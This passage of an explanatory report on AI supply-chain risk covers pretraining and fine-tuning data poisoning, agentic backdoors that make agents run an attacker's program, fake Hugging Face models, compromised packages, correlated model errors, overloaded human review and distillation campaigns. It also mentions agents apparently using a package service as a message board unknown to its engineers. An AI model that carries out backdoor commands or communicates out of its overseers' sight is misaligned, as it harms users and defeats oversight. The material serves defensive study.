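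Random checks would again help little. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset would contain about 155 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

A plausible reason for the fixed number is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to teach the model a different response. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. The reasoning wouldn't apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, and experiments bear this out. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model became at predicting ordinary text when a share ε of its training data was corrupted. The loss of quality roughly followed a power law,

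Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Because ε is a share, the same 250 documents would do less and less general damage as the clean data grew. A team should therefore count documents when it worries about a backdoor, and percentages when it worries about overall quality.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned some of the examples so that it would comply when a request contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The fine-tuning result matters to many more organisations, because few can train a large model from scratch but many fine-tune one, sometimes on examples that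 outside contractors wrote.

The figure of 250 has a narrow basis, though. It comes from experiments on one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is more of a nuisance than a danger. In these experiments, the team tried no number between 100 and 250 and no model above 13 billion parameters. They assumed that the documents had already got past the developer's filters, and they measured the main backdoor straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove the backdoor. In a related test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

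### Does later training remove the poison?

Two 2026 studies of this question got opposite results. In Graf and colleagues' study, 0.1% of the training data consisted of planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the gap shrank to 2.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models, while about 40% of it survived in the smallest.

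Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor was stronger in larger models. They trained three models on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally on the victim's computer, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent.

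A difference between the two attacks may explain this. Plenty of ordinary text compares Boeing with Airbus, and later training also covers how to answer such questions, so the model has other material to learn from. Probably nothing else in training contradicts a link between a particular trigger and a particular command. The studies also measured success differently, and 32 tries give an attacker many more chances than one. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

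Hu and colleagues' result also doesn't show that the finding about 250 documents applies to agents. Their 0.1% share of poisoned data was about 500,000 documents. At that share, a rarer trigger worked on 20% of prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the same trigger made the agent produce the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run from the same series. Harmful actions may therefore take far more poisoned documents than gibberish does, although someone with automated posting software could still post 2,500.

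Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed any of this, because the poisoned agents scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger. A company that downloaded such a model and tried it on its own tasks would find that it worked.

### Who should worry about poisoning?

Some researchers think poisoning deserves little attention. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) estimated the risk of each kind of attack for an average firm as its probability times its cost. They put the probability of poisoning close to zero. They rated poisoning "unrealistic" for an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the system and "impractical" even for one with full knowledge, because someone with that much access has easier ways to do harm.

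They had several reasons. Poisoning attacks had often proved ineffective in careful evaluations. A firm can also check who labels its data and go back to a version from before an attack. They argued that an attacker who has to change a lot of data will probably gain more by putting the effort elsewhere. They also looked for recorded cases and found none in which an attacker without full knowledge had poisoned a model.

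However, their search excluded cases that relied only on human effort, such as that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. The people who tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter didn't need inside knowledge either. Both systems learned from whatever the public sent them, and poisoning is a realistic threat to systems like that.

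Otherwise, the judgement and the newer experiments mostly concern different systems. Raff and colleagues had in mind a firm that collects its own data, has people label it and trains its own classifier. A factory that photographs its own bottles is such a firm, and an outsider has almost no way to poison its data. The experiments on web text concern developers who train on billions of pages that nobody has read. Other firms fall in between because they take much of their training data from public sources, as some respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey did. Carlini and colleagues' findings apply directly to those that download pictures from a published list.

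A poisoning attack that isn't worth the effort against one firm may be worth it when many firms use the same model. Suppose a poisoning campaign costs $20,000 and the attacker can make $50 from each firm it reaches. The attacker would lose money by poisoning one firm's private classifier, but could make $250,000 by poisoning a model that 5,000 firms download. So even if a firm is right that nobody would bother to poison its own data, it may still run a model that was worth poisoning.

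There is little evidence of attacks on web-scale data. Carlini and colleagues looked for altered images on websites that had changed owners and found no sign of an attack in either dataset they checked. In October guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) states that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, but it names no victim. So far, the evidence of danger to large language models comes mainly from laboratory work. Anyone who trains one should take the danger seriously, because retraining from scratch is so expensive. A firm that only uses one can't inspect the training data, so its main decision is which supplier to trust.

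### Fake models and compromised packages

Attackers have had much more visible success with the software around models. Marshall and colleagues observed in 2019 that breaking into the software underneath a machine-learning system was still easier than attacking the learning itself, and the recent cases fit that observation well.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks, someone put a fake copy on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS. The security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in the copy on May 7, when it was among the most popular items on the site (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The fake's description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction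 to run a small program after downloading.

That program ran decoy code that looked like a model loading. It then called a function that was named as if it checked the file's integrity but actually fetched instructions from a public website. On Windows computers, these instructions installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the instructions were on another site, the attacker could change them without touching the copy on Hugging Face. A scan of the model's weights would have found nothing wrong, since the malicious code was in the loading program.

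The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, enough to make it the top trending item. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The attacker probably manipulated the download count too, so it doesn't show how many people downloaded the fake, and nobody has published a count of the victims. Popularity is poor evidence of safety because these numbers are easy to forge.

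Hugging Face removed the copy, but HiddenLayer found six others uploaded on April 24 under a different account, with a nearly identical loading program. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake on Windows to wipe the machine and change every password stored on it. Deleting the download wouldn't have been enough, because the thief already had the passwords.

Six weeks earlier, attackers had reached users of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to hundreds of different language models. In that attack the package was genuine, but two malicious versions of it appeared on Python's public package registry on March 24, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. Even a customer who had vetted LiteLLM thoroughly might not have known about Trivy.

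Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were safe from the attack, though they may not have known why. That installation lists the exact version of every package it uses, which programmers call pinning, so it didn't pick up the new releases. Customers who installed the newest version during the attack got the malicious one. They could go back to an earlier version, since LiteLLM checked its previous 20 releases, an outside firm reviewed the work, and neither found signs of tampering.

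Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to health organisations in England, reports that the first version was uploaded at 10:39 and that the registry blocked them at 13:38, about three hours later. A team that searched its records for only the 40 minutes could miss an infected computer, so it should search the full three hours.

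The same problems affect model files. Some common formats can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. The Australian agency cites 2025 research which found that people were still uploading such malicious files to popular sites without security checks flagging them. The agency recommends formats that hold only the weights. This prevents code from being hidden in the model file, but wouldn't have protected anyone who ran Open-OSS's separate loading program.

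### What a signature establishes

Hashes, signatures and other records help a team notice changes, but people often overestimate what they prove. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the hash was computed from. If an attacker replaces both the file and the published hash, the new file will still match, so the team should get the hash from somewhere the attacker is unlikely to control.

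A digital signature also links a file to a person or organisation. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the file is safe or that only the publisher had the key. A signature from OpenAI would have helped users tell the real Privacy Filter from the fake, but only if they knew to check that the signature was OpenAI's, because Open-OSS could have signed its own files too.

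Raff and colleagues suggest using signatures to defend against data poisoning. When somebody labels a picture, the system signs the picture and label together. If anyone later changes either one, the signature no longer matches. An attacker would then have to alter the picture before it reached the labeller, or get a job as a labeller. Signatures only protect data after it is signed. If a company takes 10,000 poisoned pictures from a hijacked website and signs them, the signatures will all be valid. The Australian guidance makes the same point about hashes and signatures in general, which verify data only against its source and can't detect changes made before publication.

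A provenance record goes further back, with a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. Such a record can be valid and still mislead, as attackers showed on May 11, 2026. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, they took over the publishing process of TanStack, a collection of packages for building websites, and released 84 malicious files in 42 packages. The malicious code then spread by itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

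The files had valid provenance records because the attackers used the real build system and signed with a login token taken from its memory. Several reports described the records as meeting SLSA's Level 3. According to SLSA, the build system lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. That may well be right, but a customer who checked only the signature could not have known. A team that relies on a provenance record also needs evidence about the system that issued it.

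An AI bill of materials lists the datasets and models that went into a system, along with details such as its known limitations. A software bill of materials lists its packages. The Australian agency advises organisations to require both from suppliers and keep them up to date. They are most useful on the day of an attack. On March 24, a company with a complete list could have searched it for the two bad versions of LiteLLM in minutes, instead of asking every team what it had installed.

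The agency also recommends keeping a register of the exact model versions that an organisation has tested and approved, so that staff know which version to go back to if something goes wrong. They can go back to it only if they have kept the model file, because a publisher can withdraw a model and a hosting company can retire it.

A list can't show that its entries are safe, and it includes only what the supplier knew about and chose to declare. A model's entry could accurately read "public web text, 2025" even if 250 of the pages came from an attacker. An ordinary list of LiteLLM's components would probably have left out Trivy, because the scanner checked the package but wasn't part of it. To find it, a customer would have had to ask LiteLLM which tools had access to its publishing passwords.

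## What depends on the system downstream?

LiteLLM depended on Trivy, and LiteLLM's customers depended on LiteLLM. A team that has listed what its system relies on can also list who relies on the system's outputs.

To find out, the team follows each output until a person or a program does something because of it. For each of these consumers, it asks what a false positive (flagging something harmless) and a false negative (missing something harmful) would cost, whether anyone could undo the action, how soon an error would come to light, and who checks. The website that blocks forbidden pictures might list four consumers of its classifier's score:

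| Consumer | False positive | False negative | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload blocker | A harmless picture stays off the site | A forbidden picture goes up | Yes, unless people have copied the picture | Within hours | Reviewers, if a user complains |
| Account suspension | An innocent user is locked out | A troll keeps posting | Mostly | Within a day | Support staff |
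| Reports to the police | Officers investigate an innocent person | A crime goes unreported | No | After weeks or months | An officer |
| Monthly figures for advertisers | The count is slightly high | The count is slightly low | Yes | Perhaps never | Nobody |

All four use the same score, but they shouldn't all act on it at the same point. Let p be the chance that a picture is forbidden, F the cost of a false positive and N the cost of a false negative. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average and doing nothing costs pN, so acting is worthwhile when

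p > F / (F + N)

If wrongly blocking a picture is 1.5 times as bad as letting a forbidden one through, the site should block pictures that are at least 60% likely to be forbidden (1.5 ÷ 2.5). If wrongly reporting someone to the police is 50 times as bad as failing to report a real offender, the site shouldn't report anyone who is less than 98% likely to be an offender.

The speed of the action matters as much as its cost. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers, mentions that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. That is about $10 million a minute, so a check at the end of the day would have come too late to prevent the loss.

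An attacker may want either kind of error. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, someone submits a genuine antivirus program as malware, so that detectors learn to flag it and customers lose their protection. In another, trolls misuse a word until an automated filter bans it, which shuts out people whose names contain it. The team should therefore ask who would gain from a false positive as well as who would gain from a false negative. (An agent's actions are downstream too, including any that injected text sets off.)

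### Consumers that nobody listed

The table includes only the consumers the team knows about. Sculley and colleagues warn about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. This often happens because the model writes its predictions to a file or log that other teams can read, and an engineer with a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

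Suppose the website's classifier gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the scores have always been too high. Only 60% of the pictures that score 0.8 are forbidden, and only 20% of those that score 0.5. The engineers know this, so they set the upload blocker to act at 0.8. Another team, which runs a version of the site for teenagers, finds the scores in a log, tries a few settings, and decides to hide everything that scores 0.5 or more, without telling anyone. This threshold is sensible if hiding a harmless picture from a teenager is only a quarter as bad as showing a forbidden one (0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%).

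A year later, the classifier's engineers correct the scores, so that 0.6 now means a 60% chance. They move the blocker's setting from 0.8 to 0.6 and confirm that it blocks exactly the same pictures as before. But the teenagers' site still hides pictures at 0.5, which now means 50% instead of 20%. If 10,000 pictures a day fall between 20% and 50%, and 30% of them are forbidden, teenagers can now see 3,000 forbidden pictures a day that the site used to hide. No program has crashed, and the classifier's own tests show an improvement, so the problem will probably go unnoticed until a parent complains.

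Sculley and colleagues describe this kind of accident, in which one model adjusts to another's miscalibrated signal and someone then silently corrects the signal. They recommend restricting access to outputs, so that every consumer has to ask for it, and agreeing in writing on what each consumer can expect. The engineers could also have published the corrected scores under a new name and kept the old ones until every consumer had switched. That would have meant maintaining two versions for a while, with the old one gradually going out of date.

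A **correction cascade** can cause trouble even when everyone knows about the dependency. Suppose the classifier scores drawings 0.3 too high, and a team that handles drawings trains a small model to subtract 0.3. If the classifier's engineers then fix the error, the small model will keep subtracting 0.3, and a drawing that deserves 0.7 will get 0.4 and go up on the site. When several corrections depend on each other, improving any one part can make the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock. They suggest teaching the original model to handle the special case, or accepting the extra work of building a separate one.

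In a **feedback loop**, a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. If the website trains its next classifier only on pictures that it published, the new classifier will never learn which of the blocked ones were harmless. The website could find out by publishing a small random sample of borderline pictures, though some of them would be forbidden. Loops can also run through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models predict share prices. A bug in one company's model changes what it buys, which changes the prices that the other company's model uses, even though neither company would list the other as a consumer of its model's outputs.

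Sculley and colleagues describe these patterns from experience but don't count how often they cause harm. Evidence from later systems is mostly indirect. The engineers who repaired OpenAI's package service in July 2026 didn't know that agents were using it as a message board, so the agents were, in a sense, undeclared consumers. Commercial models also keep changing after customers have built on them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses records of nine commercial services from 2020 to 2022. On one dataset, the error rate of Amazon's service for judging the tone of a text fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. Most customers benefited, but any who had built a correction for the old errors would have had to recheck it.

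### Five employers, one model

When a model has consumers in many organisations that know nothing about each other, its errors can affect the same people repeatedly.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they all use one model and one pass mark, the chance is 20%. Out of 10,000 good applicants, about 3 would be rejected by all five in the first case and 2,000 in the second. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

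*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if errors were independent. The ratio is 1 if errors are independent. For the five employers that share one model, it is 0.2 ÷ 0.00032 = 625.

Real systems fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together, even when they share only some of their parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained sets of simple models on census and credit data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although their average accuracy was nearly identical. The results for shared foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed. In the image tests, models that started from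 a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A shared component is therefore a reason to measure how often systems fail together, but it doesn't prove that they will.

Toups and colleagues found that commercial services tended to fail on the same inputs in all eleven of their datasets. On one set of spoken digits, the services from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 ≈ 2.7% of the recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Updates would have done little for someone whose voice none of the services understood. When one service improved, on average only 10% of its gains were on inputs that the other two also got wrong, even though such inputs made up 27% of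 the possible gains.

The best evidence about employers comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers usually rejected those applicants without a person looking at them. Of the applicants who tried four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴), though the comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others. Of those who tried ten positions, 4% got no recommendations.

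Only 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and very few people applied to two companies that used the same model. Most of the overlap arose because an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days and different models gave similar weight to the same results. Even an employer that asked pymetrics for its own model would therefore have judged applicants much as the others did.

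The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when the simulated applicants tried only jobs related to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers compared these results with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, which sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, such as the kinds of job, so the contrast doesn't prove that the shared vendor was the cause. The pymetrics data also don't show who would have done the job well, so some of the people rejected everywhere may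 have been poor candidates, unlike the good applicants in the five-employer example.

### Does sharing a model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger of algorithmic monoculture is exaggerated. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten of them will be out of work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though a shared algorithm changes who those ten are. When companies share an algorithm, the applicant ranked second at one company is ranked first at the next, because the top applicant has already taken a job.

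This seems right for jobs, so if each employer has a fixed number of posts to fill, the five-employer figures overstate how many people are left out. But it holds only because the number of jobs is limited, whereas a bank can wrongly flag any number of customers as fraudsters. If five banks use the same faulty fraud detector, an honest customer can lose access to all five without anyone else gaining an account. A team can therefore ask whether someone else gets the opportunity when a person is wrongly rejected.

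Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm loses information that several could have supplied. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) had already shown this with a model in which two firms hire one person each, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm has to take the second name on the same list. If it had used its own staff, it would have had a new assessment of everyone who was left.

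Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, two firms that both use the same vendor's ranking can hire worse people on average than if neither used it, even though each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. This can happen without an attack or unusual event. It doesn't happen when the shared ranking is accurate enough to beat two independent ones.

The size of the loss in practice is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan say a vendor could combine several algorithms into one and keep most of the information, though they aren't sure this is feasible.

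### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An organisation might try to avoid shared failure by buying its language model from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this would help by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second set of questions, mostly with nine wrong options, 349 models agreed on the wrong answer in 42% of such cases, compared with about 13% by chance.

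Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that always buys the best model available may therefore have much the same errors as its competitors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent rankings, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). As with pymetrics, some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

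These correlations also make it harder to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each grader gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Asking the same model several times is even less useful. The number of independent opinions that N equally correlated ones are worth is roughly

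N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running the same model. Ten such agents are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated betting market, ten of them were right 67.6% of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

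Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how to interpret such measurements. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who never meet will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement in Kim's data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard. In the larger and more varied group of models, difficulty couldn't explain all the shared behaviour, and what remained seemed to depend on the models' developers and families.

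When two models fail together, the reason makes little difference at first to someone who depends on the outputs, because the second model won't catch the first one's error. The reason matters when the team looks for a remedy. If the models share a blind spot, a model with different training might help. If the cases are hard, the team needs better information about them or a person with expertise the models lack.

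### The fallback is a dependency too

Many systems send doubtful cases to people. This makes the people a downstream dependency, and they have a limited capacity. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write the average cost of a case as

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback

where a is the share of cases that the model refers. Suppose the website checks 100,000 pictures a day, at a tenth of a cent each for the classifier and 50 cents for a human review. At a referral rate of 1%, it needs 1,000 reviews and spends $600 a day. At 10%, it needs 10,000 reviews and spends $5,100.

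The website may not be able to find enough reviewers at any price. Five reviewers who each work eight hours have 2.4 minutes per picture for 1,000 pictures, but only 14 seconds per picture for 10,000. If they keep spending 2.4 minutes on each, the backlog will grow by 9,000 pictures a day. An attacker could deliberately cause this increase by uploading about 9,000 pictures that the classifier can't classify confidently. The trolls in the website's threat model can each produce a thousand variations overnight, so nine of them would be enough.

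Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker can also build the overload into the model. They studied systems with a certifier, software that tries to prove that no small change to an input would alter the model's answer. If it can't prove this, the system declines to answer and uses its fallback. They added 1% more images to the training data, each with a small white patch in one corner and a random label. The model never learned a stable answer for images with the patch, so the certifier often failed on them.

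In one test on handwritten digits, the share of patched images that the certifier could approve fell from 97.2% to 33.8%. The share for ordinary images stayed at about 97%, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack. The effect depended heavily on the settings. The same attack reduced the share by only about one percentage point when the certifier had to allow for larger changes, but the drop was 95 points in the worst case the researchers found. They describe how an attacker could target an app store that checks new apps for malware by hiding the trigger in a piece of code that many apps include. All of those apps would then need manual review at once.

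This was a laboratory study, but fallbacks also fail without an attacker. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the traffic jams. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the cars' link to their human helpers was failing too.

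Some of the stalled taxis were blocking other taxis. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Waymo said it would update its software to handle power cuts better (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025).

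The average referral rate is a bad guide to how many reviewers a system needs, for the same reason that the average rejection rate was for the five employers. Cases are not independent, because a power cut, a new kind of picture or an attack affects many of them at once. If the website's referrals were independent, a 1% rate would produce between 900 and 1,100 reviews on almost every day, and a team with a little spare time could cope.

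The team also has to decide what happens when the review queue is full. If the website publishes unreviewed pictures, trolls can get forbidden ones through by flooding the queue. If it holds them back, a competitor or a vandal can flood the queue to stop ordinary users from posting.

### How well do people catch the errors?

Even with enough time, a reviewer helps only if she notices what the model missed. How often that happens varies a lot with the task. Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling a random sample of photographs in which all three commercial services had misread the emotion on a person's face, so a human reviewer would probably have caught many of those errors.

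For skin disease, however, Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with several models on the same medical images and found that the dermatologists tended to be right or wrong together, even more than the models did. A second dermatologist would therefore catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than their individual error rates suggest. The models also agreed with each other more often on images of darker skin, whether they were right or wrong, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't vary with skin tone.

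In these comparisons, people judged each case for themselves, so the results don't show how well people judge after seeing the model's answer, which may make them less likely to disagree. People can also make the wrong decision after a correct alert. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026, the staff who investigated it found the message board and still let the run continue.

Reviewers also can't correct errors they never see. The positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications each, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues point out that nobody could review them all by hand. A recruiter who interviews only recommended applicants may notice a bad recommendation, but will never meet the good applicants the model rejected. To find those errors, the employer would also need someone to review a random sample of rejected applications.

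The website can test its reviewers by adding pictures with known answers to the queue. Suppose it adds 50 forbidden pictures on a normal day and the reviewers catch 45, then adds 50 more on a day with ten times as many referrals and they catch 30. The share they miss has risen from 10% to 40%, even if they cleared the whole queue on both days.

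## Which defences do the answers call for?

Human review, like every alternative to it, suits only some deployments. The table matches common answers to the five questions with the defences they usually call for.

| Answer | Defence | How it works | What it costs | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can supply inputs | Access limits | People must register, pay or prove who they are before the model reads anything from them | Some honest users give up | Fake or stolen accounts; strangers' text that a trusted user passes on |
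| Anyone can send unlimited queries | Rate limits and lockouts | The system stops answering after a set number of queries or refusals | Heavy legitimate users reach the limit too | Attackers with many accounts |
| The training data is sensitive | Differential privacy | Training limits the effect of each record and adds random noise | Accuracy, sometimes a lot of it | Facts that occur in many records; copying of the model's abilities |
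| Nobody has vetted the upstream sources | Signed data | A signature no longer matches if anyone changes the data after signing | Managing keys and records | Data that was already bad when someone signed it |
| An upstream source may turn out to be bad | Rollback | Staff go back to an earlier version of the data or model | Storage, and any improvements made since | Harm already done, such as stolen passwords |
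| Nobody can undo the downstream actions | Human approval | A person approves each action before it happens | Delay and staff time | Overloaded or inattentive reviewers |

An agent that reads strangers' text also needs limits on what it can do afterwards, such as those set by the Rule of Two or a design like CaMeL.

The table leaves out robust training, the defence that researchers have studied most. It trains a model to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. Whether it is worthwhile depends on a few numbers that can differ widely between deployments of the same model.

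### Limits on access and queries

A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, criminals obtained $77 million by fooling the system with stolen photographs and deepfakes that moved like a live person. The paper recommends registering each person once, face to face, and issuing them a cryptographic key to sign invoices with. A better face recogniser might have stopped some of the criminals, but with this system they would have to steal a key, however good their deepfakes were.

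Cheaper barriers work on the same principle, that getting past them should take more effort than fooling the model. A service can ask for a payment card at sign-up or add simple hand-written rules. It can also retrain its model every few months, so that an attack developed on the old version may fail on the new one.

Lockouts are useful because attackers rarely succeed at the first attempt. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked deployed systems, they seldom did, even though they knew every component and all the model's parameters. They suggest that after several wrong inputs from someone, a system should stop processing that person's inputs and stop showing the results. They also noticed that, on video, a physical attack tends to work in some frames and fail in others, so a verdict that keeps changing can be a warning sign.

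A limit on each account does little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese AI companies, which wanted the answers to train their own models. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each, and replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned. A limit low enough to stop them would probably also block many honest customers.

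Attackers can also divide their queries between companies. In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warn that Chinese developers spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that nobody sees the whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began by early July 2026 and extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, not by breaking into a database.

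These campaigns are evidence against Raff and colleagues' 2023 view that model theft made little sense. They argued that a thief could usually build his own model with less effort, and that a copy would always be behind the original. Copying a translation service with over 100 languages, for example, would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, once for each language pair. Their reasoning still seems right for an ordinary firm's classifier, but not for the leading language models, which cost so much to develop that several companies apparently found copying them worthwhile.

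A provider can respond by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. If a 99% cut applied to the 16 million exchanges, 160,000 would remain, about as many as the smallest of the three campaigns collected. So the defence makes copying much slower, but a patient attacker can still collect some data.

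### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If we ignore δ, adding one person's record can make a given outcome at most 7.4 times as likely when ε = 2 and 148 times as likely when ε = 5.

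In an ordinary training step, the computer works out how each example would change the model and applies the average. The private version first caps each change at a fixed size to limit any one example's influence, then adds random noise to the total.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how well private training protects personal details. They fine-tuned four small language models on data that included 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. With ordinary training, Llama 3.2 produced 64% of the details that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With private training at ε = 5, the four models produced none in 9,600 attempts.

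Shrinking the changes without adding noise took fewer resources but was unreliable. It helped some models, but Gemma 3 produced 83% of the details that were repeated 50 times in its training data, compared with 62% after ordinary training.

The full method sharply reduced some models' accuracy on one of the tests, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma 2's fell from 87% to 74%. A fourth model dropped from 54% to 32%, about what it would score by guessing.

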